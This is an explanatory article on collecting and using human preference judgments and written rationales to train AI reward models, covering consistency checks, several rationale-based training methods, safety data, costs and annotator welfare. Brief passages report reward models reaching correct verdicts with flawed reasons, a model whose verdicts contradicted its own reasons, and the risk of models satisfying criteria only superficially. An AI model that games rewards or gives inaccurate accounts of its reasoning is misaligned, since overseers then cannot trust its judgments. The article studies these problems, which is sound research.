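Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argued in *Position* (April 2026) that many recorded preferences may not be genuine. They distinguish four kinds of response. An annotator may have no preference and answer only because the form requires it, may construct a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, may have misread the task, or may hold a real preference that they would express again under other conditions.

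To tell these apart, the researchers propose four checks:

| Check | What the developer does | What an inconsistent result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeats an item in a later session | No real preference |
| Wording | Asks about equivalent content in different words | A preference constructed on the spot |
| Order | Changes the order of the answers | A choice made with little effort |
| Related items | Asks several questions about the same value | No settled view on that value |

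In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a scale up to 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to having no preference, 14 to constructed preferences, four to mistakes and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These attributions are their interpretations. They also selected the cases because the scores differed, so the numbers don't show how common such responses are.

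PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, gives a better idea of how often ratings change with wording. It contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases, and by 15 or less in 70.8%. One annotator rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

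More consistent annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the labels toward leniency. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict annotators may look reliable partly because of the scale. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces better reward models.

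They also answer the objection that careless work explains the results. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Personal characteristics did little to predict the inconsistencies, so a developer could not remove them by screening out certain kinds of people. To limit the cost, they suggest repeating only a small share of items.

Rationales could help reveal a problem that these checks miss. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass every consistency check, even though they are measuring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators and comparing groups statistically. Rationales such as "B has more facts" and "B is kinder" would give the developer an early sign of the problem, even if they don't fully explain either choice.

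A scale without a tie option, like Nvidia's, forces annotators to choose even when they see no difference. If they must also explain the choice, they have to invent a reason. Survey researchers have found that answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know". A "no preference" button would let annotators report that they have no preference, without having to justify an arbitrary choice.

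## Training on written explanations

A rationale can help in training even if it doesn't describe why the annotator made the choice. Suppose an annotator rejects an advertisement at a glance and notices only while writing the explanation that it exceeds the user's limit of 100 characters. The advertisement is still too long, and a model can learn from the explanation to count characters. To be useful for training, an explanation has to be true of the answers, be relevant to their quality, and add information that the choice alone doesn't provide.

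Developers have tried four ways of training on written explanations. Some train a reward model to write the explanations. Others add them to the language model's training loss. Others turn them into yes-or-no criteria for scoring answers, or into a checklist for a generative reward model, which writes out its reasons before it gives a verdict. In the cleaning-products record, the annotator wrote that B tells the user what to keep apart and that A leaves them at risk. A model that imitates explanations learns to produce those sentences, while a model scored with a checklist gets credit for making the same points in any words.

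### Imitating the explanation

For HelpSteer2-Preference, whose annotators justified each choice, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to read a prompt and two answers, write an annotator's explanation, and finish with a sentence naming the better answer. They then removed parts of this text to see what each contributed:

| What the model learned to write | RewardBench | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
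|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Same, with one explanation per pair instead of up to three | 86.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Only the number of the better answer | 90.0 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Nothing (Llama 3.1 before this training) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |

Training on explanations worked better than no training but worse than training on the choice alone. Most of the gap between explanations and choices came from the reasoning part of the test, which covers math and code. The researchers had left coding prompts out of the dataset, so the model could learn little about code from the explanations. On difficult chat, which is closest to the training data, the model trained on explanations scored about two points higher than the one trained on choices alone.

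Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by following people's explanations. They warn that they had only about 6,600 general tasks, with free-form explanations, and that a larger or more structured dataset might give a different result. The figures come from single models, so a gap of two points is not strong evidence.

The loss probably explains part of the problem. If $r_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the explanation and $v$ is the verdict, the loss is

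$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(r_t \mid x, y_1, y_2, r_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi(v \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)$$

A 40-word explanation has about 50 tokens, while the verdict can be a single token. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to predict the annotator's wording, and Chen and colleagues found that much of this wording is personal habit. A model that writes "B is clearer and more detailed" in an annotator's style gets a low loss on many pairs without checking the answers. When it judges new answers, it also has to choose a reason before its verdict, and a poor reason can lead it to the wrong one.

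### Adding the explanation to the DPO loss

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, kept the preference and the explanation apart. They started from the probability that an annotator makes a certain choice and gives a certain reason for it. This is the probability of the choice multiplied by the probability of the reason given the choice. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and adding a weight $\gamma$ gives

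$$L = -\log \sigma(g) \;-\; \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

where $g$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss. The language model thus learns to favor the preferred answer and, as a separate exercise, to explain why it is better. The explanation comes after the verdict here, so a badly written one can't change which answer the model learns to favor on that pair.

The weight $\gamma$ needs to be chosen carefully because, at $\gamma = 1$, the explanation can account for nearly all of the loss. For example, if an explanation has 60 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, its log-probability is about −42, while the preference term at a gap of 1 is 0.31.

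A language model wrote all of the rationales. The researchers showed it both answers, told it which one was preferred, and asked it to explain the preference. In the main experiments, this was the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they later trained. They used up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, and had GPT-4o judge the results.

On Orca, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time. Training with rationales reached that rate with 3,000 pairs, and its win rate eventually rose above 66%. The model trained with rationales also beat the DPO model more than 60% of the time on both datasets. Its answers were much shorter, less than a fifth as long on Orca. It was slightly more accurate on a set of trivia questions, by 0.8 points after training on Orca and 1.6 after training on UltraFeedback.

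It is odd that this worked, because the model's own explanations add no information about what people want beyond the choices already in the data. The explanations often mention features such as clarity and conciseness, which may have kept the model from inferring that longer answers are better. Just and colleagues found that general explanations led to faster learning than detailed ones, perhaps because a comment like "more concise" applies to more pairs than a remark about one sentence.

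They also trained models on bad rationales. A model trained on shuffled explanations, each attached to a different pair, won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original explanations. A model trained on explanations with their meaning reversed won 10%. These results show that irrelevant or false text does damage, but not that the good explanations taught the model people's reasons, since training a model to write about the wrong question would harm it anyway. A better control would have been relevant text that explains nothing, such as a summary of the two answers.

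The experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters and no data collected for safety. They support adding a short machine-written explanation to a small preference dataset, but they provide little evidence about the value of paying people to write one.

### Turning feedback into yes-or-no criteria

Nvidia's next dataset, HelpSteer3, contains far more human-written text. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Three to five people judged each pair and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators for science and code needed a relevant degree or work experience. Many of the same answers also have feedback from up to three people, who each wrote a paragraph about that answer alone.

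In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) converted these paragraphs into yes-or-no judgments. A language model read each paragraph and listed the principles by which the annotator had judged the answer, such as "accuracy of information". For each principle, the model quoted the supporting words from the paragraph and recorded whether the answer satisfied the principle. If an annotator wrote that some code worked but had no comments, the model would record "yes" for correctness and "no" for inline comments.

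The researchers then filtered the list heavily:

- They removed principles whose supporting quotation did not appear in the feedback, which was true of about 2%.
- They removed "helpfulness", since it is an overall verdict and every annotator had been told to start with it.
- They removed principles that an answer satisfied only partially, about 14%, because "partially" could mean anything from 10% to 90%.
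- They kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had mentioned something very similar.

The last filter cut the list from about 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of them against the original feedback, and a majority agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time. The filter also partly protects against invented reasons, because three people who make up a reason independently are unlikely to make up the same one. However, it also removes faults that only one careful annotator noticed.

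The reward model reads a prompt, one answer and one principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its score is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A 90% chance of "Yes" gives a score of 2.2, 50% gives 0, and 10% gives −2.2. A positive score means that the answer probably satisfies the principle, so unlike a Bradley-Terry score, it can be interpreted without comparing it to another answer's score.

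The team used RM-Bench and JudgeBench to compare this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on choices between similar answers. RM-Bench measures whether a reward model detects subtle errors when the two answers also differ in style, and JudgeBench has difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, safety part | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 91.4 | 68.9 |
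| One principle (helpfulness) in training | 79.9 | 92.7 | 71.4 |
| Many principles in training, only "accuracy of information" in the test | 81.9 | 92.2 | 70.9 |
| Many principles in training, a suitable one for each part of the test | 83.6 | 96.9 | 76.3 |

When the test used only one principle, the model trained on many principles scored 2.0 points higher on RM-Bench than the model trained on one, but 0.5 points lower on JudgeBench. Choosing a suitable principle for each part of the test added another 1.7 points on RM-Bench and 5.4 on JudgeBench. Being able to choose the principle helps a developer who knows what kind of prompt to expect, but the way the researchers did it inflates the scores in the last row.

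The safety part of RM-Bench contains prompts that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. The researchers gave the reward model the principle "safety compliance" for the prompts it should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" for the harmless ones. The principle therefore identifies the kind of prompt, which is the hardest part of the task. With the same principle for both kinds, the safety score was 92.2, less than a point above Bradley-Terry. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the principle was "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with logic puzzles, so the researchers may have picked it because it scored well.

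The team also built a version that reasons before it answers "Yes" or "No", and used it to train Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On Arena Hard v2, a newer version of the test of difficult user requests, Qwen3 32B scored 44.0 before this training, 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model, and 55.6 after training with the reasoning version. The principles probably explain some of the difference between the last two scores, but the two reward models also differ in that only one reasons at length.

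### A checklist of the annotator's reasons

Generative reward models are usually trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes several judgments of the same pair of responses and is rewarded for each one that ends in the annotator's choice. Rewarding only the final answer works well for math, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number. But a guess between two responses is right half the time, so the model can be rewarded for judgments with bad reasoning.

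Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' reasons with those of HelpSteer3's annotators to measure how often the models gave flawed reasons with a correct verdict. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025. Reasons counted as flawed if a judge model found too little overlap with the human explanation, so some may have been sound reasons that the annotator hadn't thought of.

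They also tested whether human explanations are necessary for this. On 49 examples they had labeled by hand, GPT-5 mini could tell sound reasons from flawed ones only 49% of the time when it judged them directly. When it could compare the main points of the reasons with those in the human explanation, it was right 86% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide, and it is some of the best evidence that human explanations contain information a model can't easily supply.

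In February 2026 the Qwen team at Alibaba published a stricter method. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had a language model split each human explanation into separate reasons and drop generic remarks. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human checklist had four points:

- Answer A never names the product.
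- Answer A uses hashtags.
- Answer A exceeds the limit.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini chose B, as the humans had, but its explanation listed B's emoji and B's claim to be under 100 characters as strengths, and matched none of the four points. The larger o3 checked the lengths and found three of the four points.

Another model rates how well each machine reason matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. It then pairs the reasons so that the total rating is as high as possible, using each reason at most once. This limit prevents a vague reason such as "B follows the instructions better" from being matched with several reasons. Rationale consistency is the total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all examples.

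The best of 19 leading models of the time scored only about 0.4. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator would give. The test also limited each model to a short list of reasons, for example five, while some checklists had seven.

For training, the order of the reasons counts too. The rationale reward is

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

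where $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the model lists five, of which the first, third and fourth match. The reward is $(1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{4})/4$, or 0.60. If the matches come third, fourth and fifth, it falls to 0.36. The model therefore earns more by putting the important points first.

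The final reward is the product $R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$, where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but this failed because the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

They trained two Qwen3 models with the product and compared them with models trained in the same way on the verdict alone:

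| Model and reward | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, safety part | JudgeBench | Average of the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 91.7 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 93.2 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, verdict only | 84.9 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 93.6 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

These are large gains for a change in the reward alone, and most came on JudgeBench. Training only on the verdict also made the models' explanations worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, and rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. With the checklist, one-sided praise almost disappeared and consistency rose to 0.37. But on creative writing judged by other annotators, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, so most of the improvement didn't carry over to a new kind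 of task.

The team also used the reward models to train a language model. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, the language model scored 69.1 when trained with the checklist version and 62.0 with the verdict-only version. On difficult prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping error ranges.

Multiplying the two rewards gives a correct judgment no reward, the same as a wrong verdict, if the model's only reason is a good one that the annotator left out. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead gives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and adds a bonus if the reasons resemble the annotator's. This seems safer where explanations are short or careless, though it also lets a lucky guess keep most of its reward.

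### Stretching a small number of explanations

All of these methods need human explanations, which most preference datasets lack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, a paper from October, used 12,000 pairs with human explanations from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 with only a recorded choice. They first trained a helper model to write the checklist that a human explanation would have produced. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's judgment. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the score is

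$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If a judgment matches two of four points, misses one and gets one wrong, $q$ is $4/7$, or 0.57. If it had left out the last point instead of getting it wrong, $q$ would be 0.67. Making a false claim about an answer therefore lowers $q$ more than omitting the point. Neither a similarity score nor the Qwen team's matching rule ensures this directly.

The checklist also helps when every attempt at a pair ends in the wrong verdict. Normally the model learns nothing from such a pair, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another and they all earn zero reward. Li and colleagues show the model which checklist points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the correct choice, and let it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces one of the failed ones.

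In the reported results, EnGRICH did better than the earlier methods on seven benchmarks with two base models. Those methods included a model trained to imitate the human explanations and one trained with the Qwen team's kind of reward. Both could use only the 12,000 pairs with explanations, while EnGRICH used all 60,000, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. The method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* is the fairer comparison because it also extends to pairs without explanations.

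### Why checklists worked better than imitation

With a checklist, the reward depends on what an explanation contains, not how it is phrased. A model trained to imitate has to reproduce a particular annotator's 30 words, while one trained on a checklist can reason at any length, count characters or run through some code, as long as it arrives at the same points. This freedom is useful because annotators write down their conclusions and seldom the steps that led to them. For example, rewarding a model for correctly judging whether a response exceeds a character limit can teach it to count, which copying the sentence "A exceeds the limit" doesn't do.

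Making a checklist also filters out the weakest material. The Qwen team removes generic remarks before training, and the procedure for yes-or-no criteria keeps only points that several annotators noticed. The imitation experiment trained on whole explanations, and the score dropped by two points when it used only one explanation per pair instead of up to three. A model that sees only one person's reasons probably learns more of that person's quirks.

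The experiments also differ in other ways. HelpSteer3 has about six times as many pairs as Nvidia had for the imitation experiment, its annotators were more specialized, the Qwen models were trained by reinforcement learning, and the tests were different. Showing how much the checklist itself contributes would take an experiment with the same pairs, base model and number of explanations.

### Criteria written by the public

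Developers can also ask people for criteria directly instead of having a model extract them from free text. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did this in *CoVal* with about 1,000 people from 19 countries. OpenAI published the work in January, building on its earlier collective alignment study, which asked the public how its models should behave. Participants ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They then rated six suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own.

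After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. The full version keeps all the criteria, while a shorter "core" version has up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies adds its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average is worth $5 \times 2 = 10$. Only the author could rate a criterion that a participant wrote, so one rated 10 is also worth $10 \times 1 = 10$.

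To check the scores, 982 people ranked new sets of three answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering in 75% of comparisons for the full version and 76% for the core. Agreement with the average ordering is higher because averaging removes much of the difference between individuals.

That result needs some caution, because one of the three answers had been rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria. On the original answers, the scores matched the crowd's ordering in only 61% of comparisons with the full version and 58% with the core, although the people who ranked the answers had also written the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues note that the two sets of answers differed too much for a direct comparison. They recommend the scores mainly for diagnosis. A model trained to maximize them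 might learn to satisfy criteria superficially or write longer answers to cover them all, and it could pick up the crowd's biases.

When used for diagnosis, the criteria can distinguish answers that would get the same safety label. In one prompt, a user asks how to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. Two versions of GPT-5 refused, but only the version that reasons before answering also explained the legal risks and referred the user to an expert in Guatemalan adoption law, as the core criteria required. Its answer is more likely to stop someone from trying this, although both answers are safe.

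### "Unacceptable", and why

Before ranking the answers, participants in the OpenAI study flagged any that they found unacceptable, either for a safety violation or for very poor quality. They wrote a reason for flagging rather than choosing from a list of safety categories. They flagged at least one answer in 4,901 of 18,384 assessments, or about 27%.

When a prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef, nine of 14 participants flagged an answer saying that people definitely should. They mostly complained that it gave orders or left no room for personal choice. Only one mentioned harm, referring to how people might react to losing that choice. Another participant flagged nothing and noted that none of the answers promoted harm. One of the nine flagged all four answers and explained, "we all deserve good things".

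A fixed list of categories would probably have missed the objection to being told what to eat, since few safety taxonomies include preachiness. It came up in the written reasons, though no one had foreseen it. But a developer who counted the flags as safety labels would conclude that most people find vegetarian advocacy unsafe. Before the flags can be used for training, someone has to read the reasons and sort them, at least into harm and poor quality, which means creating a short list of categories anyway. Flags with reasons are therefore most useful early in a project, when the developer doesn't yet know what the categories should be.

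### Safety

Most of the evidence that human explanations help comes from data without dangerous content. Nvidia excluded unsafe prompts and answers from both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The yes-or-no criteria, the Qwen team's checklists and the 12,000 explanations in EnGRICH all come from HelpSteer3. A HelpSteer3 annotator might explain that an answer is too long or a function has a bug, but not why detailed instructions for a burglary are worse than a general remark about locks.

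The safety results are weak. The Qwen team's method raised the safety score by 1.5 points for the smaller model and not at all for the larger one. Training models to imitate explanations produced worse safety results than training them on the choice alone. Most of the gain from yes-or-no criteria depended on telling the reward model which prompts to refuse.

In the Qwen team's comparison, Skywork-Reward's 8-billion-parameter model scored 95.7 on the safety part, higher than either of the team's models. It outputs only a score, without an explanation, but its training data include safety examples. GRAM-R², a generative reward model whose training data include PKU-SafeRLHF, scored 96.2. These models differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a few thousand pairs about actual harms may improve safety more than good explanations of harmless pairs.

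EnGRICH comes closer to a test on safety data, because its 48,000 pairs without explanations include some from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The helper model must write safety checklists for these pairs after learning from explanations that never dealt with safety. For these pairs, its only training signal is whether the reward model picks the reply recorded as preferred. In many of the harmlessness pairs that Chehbouni and colleagues audited, even the preferred reply was harmful. A good explanation of such a pair would identify both replies as harmful and explain why one is worse, but a checklist that listed only merits in the preferred reply could receive the same reward.

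None of the language-model experiments described here trained a reward model on annotators' written reasons for judging an answer unsafe. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained on people's safety reasons, but for a simulated racing car, and annotators chose the reasons from a short list of hazards. A developer could test written reasons on language models by collecting explanations for a few thousand pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which already has safety labels and categories, and training reward models with and without the explanations. The test should include harmless questions about dangerous subjects and pairs in which both answers are unsafe, since labels and categories help least with these.

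Explanations might well help more there than on ordinary prompts. In the cleaning-products record, only the rationale mentions that the user wants to avoid an accident. Yes-or-no criteria about the answer would leave out this fact, which is about the user. A checklist could include it as a point the reward model must recognize to get full credit for preferring B.

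## What the extra fields cost

Based on two recent measurements, explaining 3,000 safety judgments could take annotators either about 30 hours or more than 250. The difference depends mainly on how much annotators have to write or say, and on how much they would have to read anyway.

### Minutes and dollars

The higher figure comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), in which professional annotators compared answers in short conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. A choice took 56 seconds on average for harmlessness and 57 for helpfulness. The annotators then watched a replay of their clicks and scrolling and explained aloud how they had decided, which took another 5.1 minutes for harmlessness and 4.6 for helpfulness.

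CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured the lower figure, a 9% increase in annotation time. Their annotators compared long answers to difficult questions about a document. Choosing the preferred answer took 419 seconds. When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each, and briefly explained their choice, the task took 455 seconds. The increase was probably small because they had to read and weigh both answers closely in either case.

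The extra 36 seconds seem to have been worthwhile. The researchers had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer each new version to the one before. Based on people's ratings, its answers would beat those of a model trained on plain choices about 73% of the time. However, the dataset was small and the difference was barely statistically significant.

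Annotators need much more time to fill in longer forms. Butenko's *Modeling human preference* describes a project with the data-labeling company Toloka in which annotators compared two answers on five criteria and justified each verdict in two or three sentences. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes on average. The project limited each person to 30 tasks a day so that a few prolific annotators wouldn't bias the data, but reaching that limit would take five hours or more.

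Nvidia's guidelines for HelpSteer3, published by Wang and colleagues, call for even more writing. Annotators write 50 to 250 words on each answer, in addition to the ratings, checkboxes and short justification of each choice. At 40 words a minute, typing alone would take 3 to 14 minutes.

Prices vary even more than times. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that a human-labeled pair cost them $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. Wages make a large difference. Annotators in Beijing earned about $8 to $9 an hour for *Aligner* (2024), while Meta's vendor paid up to $90 an hour for Community Alignment. A six-minute record costs about $0.90 at $9 an hour and $9 at $90 an hour, before training, platform fees and quality checks.

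### What 600 hours buys

Suppose a developer has 600 hours of annotation time. At four minutes each, annotators can make 9,000 bare comparisons. If labels and a written reason raise the time to six minutes, they can make 6,000, so each richer record must be as useful as 1.5 bare ones to make up for the smaller number. That figure would be only 1.09 with CH-Wang and colleagues' times, and about six with those from He and colleagues.

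Whether a reason is worth that much depends on how the developer uses it. Just and colleagues needed only a third as many pairs to reach the same win rate when they added rationales to DPO. A threefold gain would easily justify the six-minute record, but not one that takes six times as long as a choice alone. A language model wrote their rationales, so human ones might be worth more or less. When Nvidia trained a reward model to imitate annotators' explanations, it scored lower than one trained on choices alone, so the explanations would not have been worth using this way even if they were free.

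The developer can also ask for reasons on only some pairs. If every fourth comparison takes six minutes and the rest take four, 600 hours is enough for 8,000 comparisons, 2,000 of them with reasons. The form in Community Alignment worked similarly.

A few reasons may be enough for some purposes. In a study by He and colleagues, language models were given between one and eight of a person's past judgments and predicted that person's other choices. The best setup was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a model given no past judgments. Spoken reasons helped most, while records of clicks and scrolling, which cost nothing extra to collect, often made predictions worse.

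### Fatigue and chatbot-written reasons

He and colleagues let annotators take a break after any batch of ten pairs because explaining their choices took so much mental effort. An annotator who reached Toloka's daily limit would write 150 justifications, and by the end of the day would be tempted to reuse a phrase like "B covers more of the question", which fits many of the pairs.

Annotators can also use a chatbot to write a convincing rationale. In the summer of 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran surveys about drones with 250 people and recorded their typing and pasting. It counted people as likely chatbot users if they repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted to using AI. In the same five-minute survey, likely chatbot users made up 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers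 could not confirm individual cases.

The suspected chatbot answers to an open question had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and covered more themes. A quality check that rewards long, polished explanations would therefore favor them. However, only 67.4% of the participants who gave them correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read, compared with 90.9% of the rest. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of them clicked through the multiple-choice questions without paying attention. If annotators do the same, a careless choice could come with an excellent rationale and look more reliable than a choice without one.

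Professional annotators with steady work may behave better than people taking a survey for $1.25. Still, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who collect written answers had seen responses they believed came from chatbots. Of those, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected chatbot users were slower, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, but the difference was not statistically significant.

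Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific and detected no chatbot use. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting instead, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% of responses were useless, such as a plain "yes" to an open question.

A complete ban on AI tools, like the one in Nvidia's guidelines, also prevents annotators from using them to check facts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues let annotators consult search engines and chatbots but not leave the judgment to them. They then tested how much different kinds of human review improved the training data for a reward model:

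| What the annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also machine-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and detailed instructions | 3.2 |

The three groups of pairs differed but were similar in quality. The researchers did not separate the effect of the tools from that of the instructions, but the result suggests that developers should distinguish between using a chatbot to run code and using it to write the rationale.

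Extra questions can also spoil a signal that takes no extra work from annotators, such as response times. Kaufmann et al. suspect this happened in MultiPref. The form in He et al. avoids this problem by recording the choice before asking for reasons.

### Checking and paying annotators

Many developers rely on reviewers to catch careless work. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed every annotation, and the labeling company discarded the work of annotators it no longer trusted. Review raises the price of each record, especially if the reviewer has to read several paragraphs of justification.

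Reviewers also have trouble judging preferences, since a careful annotator may simply have different tastes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves when they see the same pair again. To see why this can work better, suppose that people who pay attention match an expert on 75% of pairs and repeat their own choice on 95%, while people who don't are flipping a coin. Now compare an annotator who always pays attention with one who does so on 80% of pairs:

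| Check | Always attentive | Attentive on 80% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the expert | 75% | 70% |
| Repeats their own choice | 95% | 79% |

With 100 checked pairs, chance can easily move a rate by five points, so the expert check would often fail to distinguish the two annotators. The repeat check would usually distinguish them, but someone who always picks the longer answer would pass it, and annotators may recognize a pair they have already seen.

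Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare two kinds of bonus in a mathematical model. A fixed bonus goes to annotators whose checked work reaches a threshold, while a proportional bonus rises steadily with their score. Under either scheme, the developer loses some value because it can't observe effort directly. The loss is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the fixed bonus and $1/n$ for the proportional one, where $n$ is the number of checked items. Checking 100 items instead of 25 would therefore cut the loss by about 58% with the fixed bonus and 75% with the proportional one.

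The model assumes annotators weigh pay against effort. Annotators may also learn what the check rewards. If the bonus depends on matching an expert, they earn more by guessing the expert's opinion than by giving their own.

### Reading harmful material

A longer form also makes safety annotators spend more time with disturbing text. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators spent six minutes with a conversation when they had to explain their harmlessness judgment, compared with one minute when they didn't. Collecting five opinions on an item instead of one means five people have to read it.

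The best-known account of how this work can harm people is Billy Perrigo's investigation for *Time* magazine in January 2023. OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama to label passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, which OpenAI needed to train a system to detect such text. Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Four of them told Perrigo that the work had mentally scarred them. Sama offered counseling, but the workers said that it didn't help and that pressure to be productive made sessions hard to attend. Sama disputed parts of their account. Four interviews aren't enough to tell how common such harm is, but they show that workers don't always benefit from the counseling they're offered.

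Employers can also reduce what annotators have to read. Annotators for *CommunityBench* (2026), which uses Reddit material, could skip without penalty anything that made them uncomfortable. Nvidia filtered unsafe prompts and answers out of HelpSteer3 before annotation and told annotators to flag and skip any that remained. According to Wang and colleagues, Scale AI, which supplied many of those annotators, has round-the-clock support and a hotline for anonymous complaints. These may help with pay disputes or bad managers, but they don't change what annotators have to read.

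Both ways of reducing exposure affect the data. If people targeted by a slur skip the conversations that contain it, the remaining labels come from people it bothers less. Filtering out unsafe material protects everyone, but it is why HelpSteer3 has no explanations of what makes an answer dangerous. When a developer needs people to label harmful text, narrow rules like Sparrow's can reduce their exposure.

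### When the policy changes

Labels can lose their value when a developer changes its rules, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for replacing most human safety judgments with rule-based rewards. How much work people have to repeat depends on the change and on what the original annotators recorded:

| Change | What software can convert | What someone must label again |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories merge | All records | Nothing |
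| One category splits in two | Records outside the category | Records in the category |
| A category's definition widens | Records already in the category | Other records that might now belong |
| A new category appears | Records that clearly can't belong to it | Records that might, including some labeled safe |
| Only severe harms now call for a refusal | Records with a severity level | Records without one |
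| Safety now comes before helpfulness | Pairs with separate judgments of each | Pairs with only an overall choice |

Merging categories is easier than splitting them. A developer could automatically move BeaverTails records about self-harm into PKU-SafeRLHF's psychological harm category, but someone would have to read the records in that category to find the ones about self-harm again.

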